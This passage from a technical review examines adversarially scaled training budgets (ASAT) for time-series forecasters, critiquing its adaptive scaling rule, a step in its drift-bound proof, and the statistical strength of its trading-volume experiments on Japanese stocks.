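The adaptive rule gives the newest step a smaller limit than an older step whenever its gradient exceeds the older step's by a larger factor than its value does. In the example, the newest step has four times the value of the oldest but six times the gradient, so its scale is two-thirds as large.

In many series, neighbouring values differ by only a few per cent. The order of the limits then depends almost entirely on the gradients, and the most influential step gets the smallest limit. That step is often recent. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the largest gradients tended to be at steps close to the forecast in large forecasting models pretrained on many kinds of series. For such models, the adaptive rule will tend to reverse the order set by a decay rule.

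Time-dependent and adaptive rules can agree on which step gets the largest limit. For example, a model that forecasts with a simple average has the same gradient at every step, so its adaptive scales depend only on the values. If those values are positive and rise steadily, both kinds of rule give the newest step the largest limit.

### Dependence on the zero point

The adaptive rule depends on where zero lies on the measurement scale. Suppose we add 10 to every value in the example, including the true outcome. The weights sum to 1, so the forecast also rises by 10, from 3.1 to 13.1. The error and the gradients are unchanged, and any perturbation has the same effect on the error as before.

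The scales nevertheless change from (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.333) to (0.917, 1, 0.5, 0.194). The oldest step's limit nearly doubles, and the newest step's limit falls by about two-fifths. As the added constant grows, the values become proportionally closer, and the scales approach (1, 1, 0.5, 0.167), which depend only on the gradients. Subtracting 2 instead changes the window to (−1, 0, 0, 2), and the two middle steps cannot be perturbed because their values are now zero.

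Converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin, for example, adds 273.15 to every reading. The problem also affects the kind of data Zhang and colleagues used, the logarithms of share prices and trading volumes. Changing the unit of a price multiplies the price by a constant, which adds a constant to its logarithm. A price of 2,000 yen has a natural logarithm of about 7.6, but in thousands of yen the price is 2 and the logarithm about 0.7. A price of 1,000 yen becomes 1, with a logarithm of zero, so the rule would allow no change to it. The constants in a network's first layer can offset the shift, so the network can produce the same forecasts, with the same gradients, in either unit.

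Measures of spread avoid this problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input window when they attack forecasting models. The variance of the example window stays at about 1.19 after adding 10 to every value. However, doubling all the values quadruples the variance and therefore the limit, which should only double, as it would with the standard deviation. Either measure sets one limit for the whole window. A limit that varies within the window would need a measure of spread for each time step, such as the standard deviation of nearby readings.

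### Near-zero gradients

Because the rule divides by the largest ratio, one input with a tiny gradient can shrink the limits everywhere else. Suppose the gradient at the oldest step in the original example were 0.001 instead of 0.1, with the other gradients and the error unchanged. Its ratio would rise from 10 to 1,000, and the scales would become (1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.007). The oldest step would get the full limit despite having almost no influence on the forecast, while the steps that do influence it could hardly be perturbed. The worst squared error would be 0.251, barely above the clean loss of 0.25, whereas an equal budget would give 0.348. If a gradient is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero and needs a special rule.

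The more inputs a model has, the more likely it is that at least one gradient is tiny, and the models of Zhang and colleagues have 160 inputs. To illustrate roughly, suppose all 160 inputs have the same value and the gradients are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The smallest absolute gradient would typically be around a hundredth of the median, so at least half of the inputs would have scales of about 0.01 or less.

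A larger ε can compensate for this on average, and some of Zhang and colleagues' settings fit that pattern. For their LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, they used an L2 budget throughout, with ε = 0.001 for ordinary adversarial training on both datasets. For ASAT, they used 0.1 on one dataset and 0.2 on the other. The number of attack steps also differed, which may explain some of the gap. For the Transformer, a network that weighs inputs by learned relevance, they used an L-infinity budget on the five-minute data, with a smaller ε for ASAT (0.001) than for ordinary adversarial training (0.02).

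A single ε cannot correct for differences between examples in their smallest gradient. An input that hardly affects either forecast might cause one window to receive almost no perturbation and the next a substantial one. Adding a small constant to every absolute gradient before dividing would limit the problem. With a constant of 0.1, the scales in the altered example would be (0.99, 1, 0.67, 0.57) instead of (1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.007). The constant would need tuning, and a large one would make the scales nearly independent of the gradients.

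## Distribution shift and the choice of scales

The argument that perturbation limits should follow drift depends on Theorem 2 in Zhang et al., which is about how much a model's error can grow when the data changes after training. One step of the proof is wrong, and the theorem fails when the spread of the data changes but the mean does not.

### Theorem 2

Suppose a map φ moves every training example so that the moved examples follow the test distribution. The average displacement, β, has one entry per input and equals the test mean minus the training mean. For a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem gives this bound, which holds with probability 1 − ω over the choice of training set:

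test loss ≤ training loss + k^(1/p) × R(β)/ε + M × D₂/2 + sampling term

- R(β) is the average rise in the loss under the worst perturbation with ‖δ/β‖ ≤ ε. This is the rescaled budget with the mean shift β as its scales.
- k is the number of inputs and p is the exponent of the norm. The factor k^(1/p) is 1 for L-infinity and about 12.6 for L2 with 160 inputs.
- M is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss, and D₂ is the average squared displacement.
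- The sampling term is √((ln(n/ω) + 2 ln n)/(2n)) + 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

The full statement also has a factor that tends to 1 as ε shrinks. For small budgets, R(β) is proportional to ε, so ε cancels and the theorem concerns the shape of the budget but not its size. If the theorem were correct, training against perturbations scaled by β would lower a quantity that limits the test error.

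### The weak step in the proof

The proof runs as follows:

1. Write the rise in expected loss from training to test as the average, over training examples, of the loss after the move minus the loss before it.
2. Expand the loss around each example. The change is at most the gradient times the displacement, plus M/2 times the squared displacement. The average of the squared part is M × D₂/2.
3. Replace the average of gradient times displacement with the average of gradient times β.
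4. Bound that average by the sum of the absolute products |gᵢβᵢ|, and then by k^(1/p) × R(β)/ε.
5. Add the sampling term, to pass from the expected training loss to the measured one.

Zhang and colleagues write line 3 as an equality, but it holds only when the gradients and displacements are uncorrelated, such as when every example moves by the same amount. In general, the two averages differ by the sum, over inputs, of the covariance between gradient and displacement. The loss can rise a lot if examples tend to move in directions that increase their own loss, even if the moves average to zero.

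A model with one input can illustrate the failure. Suppose the true outcome is always 0 and the model forecasts half of its input x, so that the squared error is x²/4. The inputs are uniform on [−1, 1] in training and on [−2, 2] in the test, and φ doubles each input. Both means are zero, so β = 0 and the sensitivity term vanishes. The expected training loss is 1/12. The curvature of the loss is 1/2 and the average squared displacement is 1/3, so the second-order term, half their product, is also 1/12. The bound is therefore 1/6, leaving out the sampling term, which vanishes as the training set grows, but the test loss is 1/3.

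The missing 1/6 is the average of gradient times displacement, x/2 × x, which line 3 set to zero.

The theorem is meant for distributions that are close together, but its bound fails for smaller shifts too. If the test inputs are only 10% more spread out than the training inputs, the test loss is 0.1008, which exceeds the bound of 0.0842. The omitted part is then 20 times as large as the second-order term, because the omitted part shrinks in proportion to the shift, while the second-order term shrinks with the square of the shift.

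Replacing β with each example's own displacement corrects the bound. In the counterexample, the sensitivity term becomes 1/6 and the bound equals the test loss. Under the corrected bound, scales should vary between examples, as adaptive scales do. Limits proportional to |x| are right when each input moves by a constant multiple of |x|. This happens in the counterexample, where the multiple is 1, and under any shift that multiplies all values by the same positive factor.

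When trading data are in logarithms, a given percentage change shifts every value by the same amount. If trading volumes double, every log volume rises by 0.69. If prices rise by 10%, every log price rises by 0.095. For shifts like these, the perturbation limit should be about seven times as large for volumes as for prices, but the same at every time step.

The proof also holds each outcome fixed while the inputs move, but when the level of a series rises, the outcome normally rises too. In the running example, adding 0.1 to all four past values and to the outcome leaves the squared error at 0.25, because the model's weights sum to 1. The sensitivity term still adds 0.1 to the bound. Training against this term would discourage the model from following the level of the series, even though following it is correct here.

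### Drift is unknown, and the windows overlap

β is unknown at training time, and Zhang and colleagues replace it with the adaptive rule, |x|/|g|. The rule does not estimate β, because drift is a property of the data and the rule also depends on the model. Two models trained on the same series face the same drift, but the rule gives them different scales because their gradients differ. Dividing by the gradient also does not follow from the theorem.

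The division changes what training penalises. Under an L-infinity budget, the adaptive attack raises the loss by approximately

ε × (sum of |xᵢ|) × (smallest value of |gⱼ|/|xⱼ|)

The rise therefore depends on the input to which the model is least sensitive relative to that input's value, while the bound depends on the model's sensitivity to all inputs, weighted by how much each one drifts.

A modeller could estimate past drift by comparing earlier and later parts of the training period. Zhang and colleagues split their 2017 data at random into training and development sets, so the two sets have nearly the same mean, and comparing them would show almost no drift.

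The sampling term assumes independent examples, but consecutive windows of the same stock share 11 of their 12 latest time slots, and windows for the same hour on consecutive trading days share 19 of their 20 daily readings. With the 49,728 training examples in the hourly data and ω = 0.05, the formula gives 0.019. If every twenty overlapping windows held only as much information as one independent window, the formula would give 0.073. Correlation between stocks on the same day would reduce the information further.

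The sampling term also does not depend on how flexible the model is, so it is valid only for a model chosen before anyone looks at the data. A network that memorised its training windows could have zero training loss and a large test loss, and the sampling term would be no larger.

### Budgets tied to local volatility

Under the repaired bound, the suitable limits depend on the type of shift. A change in level moves all readings of a variable by the same amount, which suits equal limits. A change in spread moves each reading in proportion to its distance from the mean, so readings from volatile periods tend to move further.

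The same limit can also be large or small depending on the local variation. A limit of 0.1 is half a standard deviation when the local standard deviation is 0.2, and a twentieth when it is 2. Standardising the whole series does not remove such differences. *DiffPTS* (2026), a paper on probabilistic forecasting, measures how far the variance of a sliding window differs from 1 after standardisation. The largest deviation is 1.01 for ETTh2, a dataset from electricity transformers that the paper classes as stationary. Since a variance cannot be negative, it must have reached 2.01 in some window. For exchange rates, the largest deviation is 0.98, so the variance there was either 0.02 or 1.98.

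A simple alternative is to set the limit at time step t to c × σₜ, where σₜ is the standard deviation of nearby readings. With c = 0.1, the limits in the example are 0.02 in the quiet period and 0.2 in the volatile one. If the nearby readings are taken from the full series rather than only from the current window, a reading has the same limit in every window that contains it. Su and colleagues require this consistency of the perturbation itself.

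The effect on the forecast still depends on when the volatile period occurs. If the local standard deviation is 0.2 at the two oldest steps of the running example and 2 at the two newest, the forecast can fall by at most 0.164. If the volatile period is at the two oldest steps instead, the forecast can fall by at most 0.056.

Estimating σₜ from a longer stretch of readings gives a steadier value but blurs sudden changes in volatility. For independent, normally distributed readings, the standard deviation has a typical error of about 35% when computed from 5 readings and about 16% when computed from 20. *GAS-Norm* (2024), a normalisation method, models the changing statistics of a series without depending on the window length. It assumes a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, so outliers disturb its estimates less. These estimates could also be used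 to set perturbation limits.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes attacks on stock forecasters with ε set to match typical daily volatility. A perturbation of this size is plausible on an ordinary day, but the size is not adjusted for calm or turbulent days.

*Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) varies the size of a perturbation within the window, though not to attack the model. The algorithm splits the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a residual. At each step, it adds the sizes of the change in trend, the change in the seasonal pattern since the previous cycle, and the residual. It then gives each sum the sign of the reading at that step, subtracts the mean, and scales the whole perturbation to a fixed fraction of the window's Euclidean norm. This scaling makes the perturbation's total size depend again on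 the zero point of the measurements.

Volatility is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. *DiffPTS* notes that the variance of solar power data changes strongly within a day. At night, output stays at zero, so a limit based on local volatility would allow no perturbation, even though someone who controls the meter could still report a positive value.

### Reversible instance normalisation

Many forecasting models already adjust for the level and spread of each window. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, introduced the usual method, known as RevIN. *NoRIN* (2026) describes it as a near-universal component of modern forecasting models. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the lookback window, gives the network f a normalised window, and reverses the operation on the output:

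forecast = σ × f((x − μ)/σ) + μ

The original version also learns a multiplier and an offset for the normalised values. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) found that removing both made almost no difference.

If every reading in the window rises by 5, μ rises by 5 and σ stays the same. The network receives the same input as before, and the forecast rises by 5. RevIN therefore handles a constant shift without adversarial training, provided the outcome shifts by the same amount.

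RevIN also limits what adversarial training can achieve. An attacker who adds 0.1 to every reading moves the forecast by 0.1, whatever the network has learned, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can always move the forecast by at least ε. Without RevIN, training with a large budget can push a model towards ignoring its inputs.

A spike has a very different effect. Suppose a window of 100 readings has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one reading is raised from 0 to 20. The mean becomes 0.2 and the standard deviation 2.23, so the network's input changes at every time step. The differences between the other normalised readings shrink to 45% of their former size, and the output is stretched by a factor of 2.23. As the spike grows, the other 99 normalised values all approach −0.1, and the network can no longer detect their pattern.

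Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, report that adding RevIN to DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, raised the mean squared error from 13.3 to 104.0 on a dataset of electricity consumption at a horizon of 96 steps. They attribute the failure to outliers that distorted the mean and standard deviation. Replacing these statistics with the median and the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) gave an error of 12.9.

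They diagnosed extreme outliers from the ratio of the standard deviation to the median absolute deviation, which averaged more than 100 million on this dataset. But the ratio also becomes huge when more than half of the readings in a window are identical, because the median absolute deviation is then zero. A perturbation limit based on the median absolute deviation would also be zero in such windows.

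Berthelier and colleagues obtained the opposite result on electricity data. With a week of hourly inputs and a one-day horizon, RevIN cut the error of PatchTST, a Transformer forecaster, from 23.55 under ordinary standardisation to 0.93. Computing the training loss on normalised values lowered it further, to 0.59. They tested on customers absent from the training data, who could have very different consumption levels, which probably explains part of the disagreement. On road traffic, where the distribution shifted little, RevIN raised the error from 6.51 to 7.30.

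Suppressing spikes is not always right. Fu and Yang point out that a spike may mark the start of a more volatile period, in which case the standard deviation it inflates could be closer to the future one. The same ambiguity affects perturbation budgets. In the 100-reading example, one spike would raise a limit of a tenth of the window's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.22 at every time step. If the spike is a sensor fault, this increase is unwarranted. The trainer should compute any measure of scale from the unaltered window, because otherwise the attack could enlarge its own budget.

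Fu and Yang also tried choosing between normalisation methods according to how often each dataset's structure changed. This did worse overall than using the median version for every dataset, so adapting the method to the data does not guarantee an improvement.

### What normalisation leaves for time-varying limits

Trainers can limit the perturbation before or after normalisation. A limit of 0.1 on the normalised values corresponds to 0.1 × σ in the original units, so the same limit at every time step already scales with the window's overall volatility. But it also allows perturbations that no attacker could produce by changing the raw readings. For example, an attacker could not add 0.1 to every normalised value, because normalisation removes a uniform shift. Including these perturbations in training may still reduce overfitting.

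Normalising each window also removes the zero-point problem of the adaptive rule, though readings close to the window's mean would still get limits close to zero.

RevIN uses a single mean and standard deviation for the whole window, so differences within the window remain. *Towards Non-Stationary Time Series Forecasting with Temporal Stabilization and Frequency Differencing* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a series into patches and shows that the patches have different distributions. Its model first normalises the window, then uses more trained components to remove patterns that vary between patches. Setting each patch's perturbation limit from its own standard deviation would follow the same reasoning.

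A change in trend also survives normalisation. Suppose the training windows have no trend on average, while later windows rise in a nearly straight line. After normalisation, the average shift runs from about −1.7 at the oldest step, through zero in the middle, to 1.7 at the newest. Scales proportional to the size of this shift would be largest at both ends of the window, a shape that neither linear nor exponential decay has.

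Normalising the inputs cannot fix a change in how the future depends on the past. Berthelier and colleagues call this conditional shift and give an example in which similar windows from one electricity customer are followed by different outcomes. They also warn that removing the level and spread can discard information that helps predict the outcome.

### Limiting the shift of a whole distribution

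Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions that future data might follow. This set often consists of all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data. The Wasserstein distance is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Ordinary adversarial training limits how far each example can move, but a Wasserstein limit applies to the average movement, so an adversary can move some examples further by moving others less.

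*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) applies this to networks that trade assets to offset the risk of a financial contract. It measures the distance between two price paths by multiplying the gap between them at each date t by a weight κₜ and taking the largest result. Doubling κₜ halves the permitted change at that date, so 1/κₜ plays the same role as the scale α in ASAT.

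Drift affects a different part of their method. They assume that the distribution moves by at most ϱ from one training path to the next, and they prove that a Wasserstein set contains the next period's distribution with high probability if its radius is at least

D × ϱ + a sampling term that falls as the effective number of paths rises

Here D is a weighted average of how many periods old the training paths are. With 100 equally weighted paths and a root-mean-square average, D is about 58. Using only the latest 20 paths lowers D to about 12, but also reduces the effective number of paths from 100 to 20. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) argues that a set centred on the unweighted past gives too much influence to old observations. D measures the age of training examples, not of time steps within a window, so drift can justify giving less weight to last year's windows without justifying a smaller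 perturbation limit at the oldest time step of the current one.

The guarantee requires a known bound on drift and independent paths, but overlapping windows are not independent. Schneider and colleagues chose the training budgets on validation data instead of with the formula. They tested the method on simulated markets whose average return and long-run variance changed steadily, and measured the average of the worst losses in the most distant test period. Perturbing the paths lowered this average by 13.1%, or by 19.2% when paths with high losses were also given more weight. Favouring recent paths without adversarial training lowered it by about 3%.

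In simulations fitted to five real shares, the combined adversarial method beat ordinary training in six of ten comparisons and matched it in three. These results support adversarial training under drift but do not isolate the effect of varying the perturbation limit by date.

### Causal and adapted Wasserstein sets

The Wasserstein set of Schneider and colleagues does not account for the order in which information arrives, so an adversary can change an early value using knowledge of later ones. Suppose a price is 0 today and 0 tomorrow, and then moves to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The adversary changes tomorrow's price to 0.01 on paths that end at 1 and to −0.01 on paths that end at −1. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but anyone who sees tomorrow's price can then tell what the final price will be.

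A causal Wasserstein distance rules out such foresight. *Time-Causal VAE* (2024) explains that the altered series up to time t may depend only on the original series up to time t. In the example, the adversary must choose between 0.01 and −0.01 without knowing the original final price. The choice is wrong half the time, and the final price must then move by 2, so the average movement is 1.01 instead of 0.01. *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a set of radius 1 excludes the altered process however small the early change is.

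The causal uncertainty set contains every process that the adversary can reach from the reference process by such non-anticipating changes, provided their average size stays within the limit. The adapted version, also called the nested distance, applies the restriction in both directions, so neither process may depend on the other's future. *Duality of causal distributionally robust optimization* (Jiang, 2024) shows that the two versions give the same worst case under mild conditions and, in discrete time, reduces the calculation to a recursion solved one time step at a time.

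Causal sets are usually smaller than ordinary Wasserstein sets, so they can give less pessimistic results. Jiang shows that the two approaches agree when the loss and the transport cost each split into separate terms for each time step. The squared error of a forecast does not split this way, because the forecast combines all the steps before the error is squared.

For forecasting, the restriction matters most when the path includes the outcome. The usual attack uses the outcome to push the forecast away from it. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 0.5 above or 0.5 below the forecast, and an attack within the budget can move the forecast by 0.1. An attacker who knows the outcome raises the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.36. An attacker who must act before knowing the outcome raises it only to 0.26, because the push reduces the error half the time.

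Whether earlier readings need the same protection depends on whether the attacker can see later readings, as someone editing an archive can but someone falsifying a meter in real time cannot. Jiang likewise gives no general rule for preferring causal sets. Causal sets also do not determine the scales, since the modeller must still decide how heavily to weight a change at each time step.

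## The trading-volume experiments with scaled budgets

Theory does not determine which scales to use, so the evidence for ASAT comes mainly from experiments with Japanese share-trading volumes. Zhang and colleagues used shares from the Topix500, an index of 500 large and heavily traded companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Their models forecast the logarithm of the volume in the next time slot from five inputs for each earlier slot: the logarithms of the opening, closing, highest and lowest prices and of the volume.

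One dataset has hourly slots, with 49,728 training examples and 26,818 test examples. The other has five-minute slots, with 106,784 training examples and 27,584 test examples. The training data come from 2017, with a random quarter held back for validation, and the test data come from January and February 2018. The three models were a linear model, an LSTM and a six-layer Transformer. The workshop paper reports averages over four runs, and the journal paper reports averages over five.

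### Clean error

The table shows the mean squared error on unaltered test data. The workshop paper tested only the decay rules.

| Paper, data and model | No adversarial training | Equal budget | Linear decay | Exponential decay | Adaptive (ASAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, hourly, linear | 0.227 | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.206 | – |
| Workshop, hourly, LSTM | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.217 | – |
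| Workshop, hourly, Transformer | 0.219 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.205 | – |
| Workshop, five-minute, linear | 0.808 | 0.669 | 0.695 | 0.675 | – |
| Workshop, five-minute, LSTM | 0.797 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.756 | – |
| Workshop, five-minute, Transformer | 0.665 | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.613 | – |
| Journal, hourly, Transformer | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.201 |

In the workshop results, exponential decay had the lowest error in five of the six rows, but equal budgets often came close. For the linear model on hourly data, equal budgets reduced error by 0.019, compared with 0.021 for exponential decay. For the Transformer on five-minute data, the reductions were 0.045 and 0.052. Linear decay did worse than equal budgets in all three five-minute rows.

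The clearest result for unequal limits is the Transformer on hourly data, where ASAT cut the error from 0.219 to 0.201. The target is a logarithm, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.57 instead of 1.60. In the journal paper, ASAT also lowered the hourly error of the linear model from 0.227 to 0.206 and that of the LSTM from 0.223 to 0.220. On five-minute data, it lowered the Transformer's error from 0.665 to 0.625, which is slightly worse than the workshop paper's result with equal budgets.

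### Significance against equal budgets

The significance tests in both papers compare scaled budgets with no adversarial training. On hourly data, the journal paper reports t-values of 2.41 for the linear model, 1.25 for the LSTM and 3.31 for the Transformer, against a critical value of 1.86 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. These tests can show that ASAT beats ordinary training, but not that its unequal limits beat equal ones.

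Zhang and colleagues did not publish that second test, but their printed means and standard deviations are enough to calculate it. Calculated this way, the Transformer's t-value is about 2.85 on hourly data (a gap of 0.018 divided by a standard error of 0.0063) and about 1.78 on five-minute data, just below the critical value. The linear model and the LSTM have t-values below 1.

One of the six comparisons passes the test, with a p-value of about 0.011. That would be fairly convincing for a single planned comparison, but a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons divides the 5% threshold by six, so the p-value would have to be below 0.0083.

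The number of runs is also somewhat uncertain. For ordinary training of the linear model and the Transformer on hourly data, the two papers report the same means and standard deviations to three decimal places on all four error measures. A fifth run would normally change at least one of these numbers. The journal paper may have reused the earlier runs as its baseline.

### Different settings for each method

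Zhang and colleagues tuned the norm, the number of attack steps and ε, and the chosen settings differ in almost every respect. A fair test of the budget's shape would keep everything else the same.

| Data and model | Equal budget | ASAT |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, linear | L2, 1 step, ε = 0.5 | L-infinity, 3 steps, ε = 0.2 |
| Hourly, LSTM | L2, 1 step, ε = 0.001 | L2, 3 steps, ε = 0.1 |
| Hourly, Transformer | L2, 2 steps, ε = 0.001 | L-infinity, 1 step, ε = 0.002 |
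| Five-minute, linear | L2, 1 step, ε = 0.001 | L-infinity, 3 steps, ε = 0.5 |
| Five-minute, LSTM | L2, 1 step, ε = 0.001 | L2, 3 steps, ε = 0.2 |
| Five-minute, Transformer | L-infinity, 2 steps, ε = 0.02 | L-infinity, 3 steps, ε = 0.001 |

In four of the six rows, the equal budget uses an ε of 0.001, the smallest value tested. One of these rows is the hourly Transformer, the only model for which ASAT has a significant advantage. An L2 budget of 0.001 spread evenly over 160 inputs changes each logarithm by about 0.00008, or 0.008% of a price or volume.

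In the workshop paper's attack experiments, an L2 attack with ε = 0.2 raised the hourly Transformer's error from 0.219 to 0.411. If the rise is roughly proportional to ε, an attack with ε = 0.001 adds about 0.001, less than half a per cent of the loss. Training against such a weak attack is almost the same as ordinary training, and both give an error of 0.219. The significant result may therefore come from comparing ASAT with a model that had hardly any adversarial training.

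The decay rules are easier to compare with equal budgets because the journal paper used the same norm, number of steps and ε for both. But if an equal budget this small made no difference on the hourly Transformer, it is odd that the even smaller decay budgets cut the error to 0.208 and 0.207. Variation between runs could plausibly explain this, since the standard deviation under ordinary training was 0.012.

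Even the size of ASAT's perturbations on the same data is uncertain. Its L-infinity limit of 0.002 is about 25 times the 0.00008 above, but only for inputs with a scale of 1. If a near-zero gradient at one input reduced most of the other scales to 0.01, the limits for those inputs would be 0.00002. Reporting the average size of the training perturbations would have settled this.

### Sensitivity to the settings

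Zhang and colleagues conclude that ε must be neither too large nor too small. Their table for ASAT with the Transformer on five-minute data shows how much the result depends on ε. The ± values are standard deviations.

| Attack steps | Smallest ε tried | Middle ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.672 ± 0.066 (ε = 0.001) | 0.625 ± 0.023 (ε = 0.002) | 0.635 ± 0.025 (ε = 0.005) |
| 2 | 0.654 ± 0.073 (ε = 0.005) | 0.630 ± 0.027 (ε = 0.01) | 0.665 ± 0.068 (ε = 0.02) |
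| 3 | 0.650 ± 0.047 (ε = 0.005) | 0.645 ± 0.039 (ε = 0.01) | 0.651 ± 0.040 (ε = 0.02) |

Ordinary training gave an error of 0.665. The best setting lowered it by 0.040, but the average over all nine settings is 0.647, only 0.018 lower. The three settings with the lowest errors also have the smallest standard deviations, and the three with the highest errors have the largest. One or two bad runs in some settings would produce this pattern. If that is the cause, the differences in the table partly reflect which settings happened to avoid bad runs.

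The errors in this table appear to be test errors, because the row for ordinary training matches the main results. The main result for ASAT, 0.625, is the lowest of the nine. If the researchers chose the setting by looking at these numbers, the reported improvement is overstated. The list of final settings also contradicts the table. It gives three steps and ε = 0.001 for this model, which isn't in the table. The setting that produced 0.625 is listed under the hourly data instead, so the two entries may have been swapped.

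The results of the workshop paper's search for the best rate of exponential decay were similarly erratic. With ε = 0.02, the Transformer's five-minute error was 0.666 at γ = 0.6, 0.613 at 0.7, 0.618 at 0.8 and 0.670 at 0.9. Equal budgets (γ = 1) gave 0.620, though possibly with a different ε. A real effect of decay would probably vary more smoothly with γ.

The preferred γ also varied widely between models. For the linear model alone, it was 0.1 on hourly data, which reduces the scale to 0.01 by the third-newest step, and 0.95 on five-minute data, which leaves a scale of 0.38 at the twentieth-newest. No single decay profile appears to suit trading volumes in general.

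The random validation split adds to the problem. Because the validation windows overlap with the training windows, a model that has fitted the peculiarities of 2017 too closely can still have a low validation error. Training runs then keep overfitted checkpoints that validation on late 2017 might have ruled out. This probably hurts ordinary training most, because adversarial training itself protects against overfitting.

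### Ablations and other forecasters

Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time. For the Transformer, making the scales proportional to |x| without dividing by the gradient gave most of ASAT's improvement. The full rule did slightly better, which they take as evidence that both factors are necessary.

But scales based on |x| may hardly vary over time in these data. The natural logarithm of a price of 2,000 yen is 7.60, and a 3% rise takes it to 7.63. The logarithm of a volume of 100,000 shares is 11.5, and doubling the volume takes it to 12.2. If the logarithms entered the model without further standardising, the scales would be about 0.62 for the prices and between 0.94 and 1 for the volumes. The rule would then mainly give volumes a larger limit than prices at every time step. An improvement from scaling by |x| alone is therefore weak evidence for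 varying the limit over time. A budget with one fixed limit for prices and another for volumes would have been a useful comparison.

Another ablation replaced the average loss over all attack steps with the loss at the final perturbation. This version did worse than full ASAT but still beat training with equal budgets in most cases. Part of ASAT's advantage therefore comes from averaging the loss, which is separate from scaling the budgets.

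Zhang and colleagues also present ASAT as a way to improve existing forecasters. They added it to DeepAR, a network that predicts a probability distribution for future values, and to M-LSTM, a version of the LSTM that works at several time scales. They again used very different settings, an L-infinity budget of 0.001 for DeepAR and an L2 budget of 0.2 for M-LSTM.

An improvement over the original forecasters would not show that the scales matter, or even that the perturbations need to be adversarial, because training with random noise can also improve accuracy. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) trained DeepAR with random noise added to both the inputs and the target values. This version forecast unaltered data more accurately than ordinary DeepAR in every comparison they report. The ASAT experiments have no random-noise control.

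### Weak baselines

Some of the models that ASAT improved were poorly trained before it was applied. On five-minute data, averaging the volumes at the same time of day over the previous 20 days gave an error of 0.700, lower than the ordinary linear model (0.808) and the ordinary LSTM (0.797). The 20-day average is itself a linear model, with a weight of 1/20 on each of 20 inputs, so the trained linear model could have matched it.

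Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the linear model had only 161 parameters and more than 100,000 training examples. A change in the market between 2017 and 2018 could have contributed. But the variation between runs suggests that training had not converged. A linear model fitted with squared error has a single best solution, so converged runs should agree closely, but on five-minute data the errors had a standard deviation of 0.072 across runs. On hourly data, exponential decay cut the standard deviation from 0.019 to 0.004, so the perturbations may have helped mainly by making training more stable.

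Two later papers from overlapping research teams better indicate what ordinary training can achieve. *Stock Trading Volume Prediction with Dual-Process Meta-Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same five-minute data. The 20-day average has an error of 0.698 in that paper and 0.700 in the ASAT experiments. Chen, Li and colleagues split the training and validation data by time and used a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of ASAT's.

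Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used hourly data in *Distributional Correlation—Aware Knowledge Distillation for Stock Trading Volume Prediction*. They describe a test period that runs to June 2018, but their test set has almost the same number of examples as the one in the ASAT experiments, and they report the same error for the 20-day average, 0.249.

| Data and model | Ordinary training, Zhang and colleagues | Exponential decay, workshop paper | Ordinary training, later paper |
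|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute, linear | 0.808 | 0.675 | 0.694 |
| Five-minute, LSTM | 0.797 | 0.756 | 0.623 |
| Five-minute, Transformer | 0.665 | 0.613 | 0.611 |
| Hourly, Transformer | 0.219 | 0.205 | 0.206 |

Chen and colleagues' LSTM without adversarial training had a much lower error than the earlier LSTM with it. Their Transformer matched the one trained with exponential decay and beat the journal version of ASAT (0.625). The hourly figure of 0.206 comes from a Transformer with one layer instead of six. A six-layer model that Li and colleagues trained to predict a normal distribution reached 0.195, lower than ASAT's 0.201.

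These comparisons show that ordinary training choices can matter as much as ASAT. Several details changed at once, so the difference could be due to the learning rate, the validation split or something else. Scaled budgets might also improve these stronger models, but neither paper tests this. Li and colleagues mention ASAT in a single sentence, and Chen and colleagues don't cite it. There appears to be no published independent replication.

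### The sensitivity plots

Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the lower errors to ASAT stopping models from relying on false clues. In the workshop paper, they plotted how sensitive linear models were to each input on five-minute data. Three ordinary models, trained from different random starting points, were sensitive to different inputs, while three trained with exponential decay were all sensitive mainly to recent time slots.

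The agreement between the second three models is encouraging, but unequal budgets aren't needed to produce it. The opening, closing, highest and lowest prices within five minutes are nearly identical, so a linear model can raise the weight on one and lower the weight on another with little effect on its forecasts, and different runs can end up with very different weights. Any penalty on large weights discourages this, including the one that comes from an equal budget. The plots include no models trained with equal budgets, so they can't show whether the agreement comes from making the budgets unequal or just from penalising large weights. Exponential decay penalises recent inputs most, so if the models still relied on them, those inputs were probably useful for forecasting.

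Another set of plots covers a single, randomly chosen five-minute example with unusually low volumes at three points in the input. The ordinary Transformer was sensitive to these points, and the one trained with exponential decay was even more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues consider the second model's decisions more reasonable for this reason. But an unusual volume can be noise as easily as a useful signal, and one example can't show which is more common.

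### Robustness to attack

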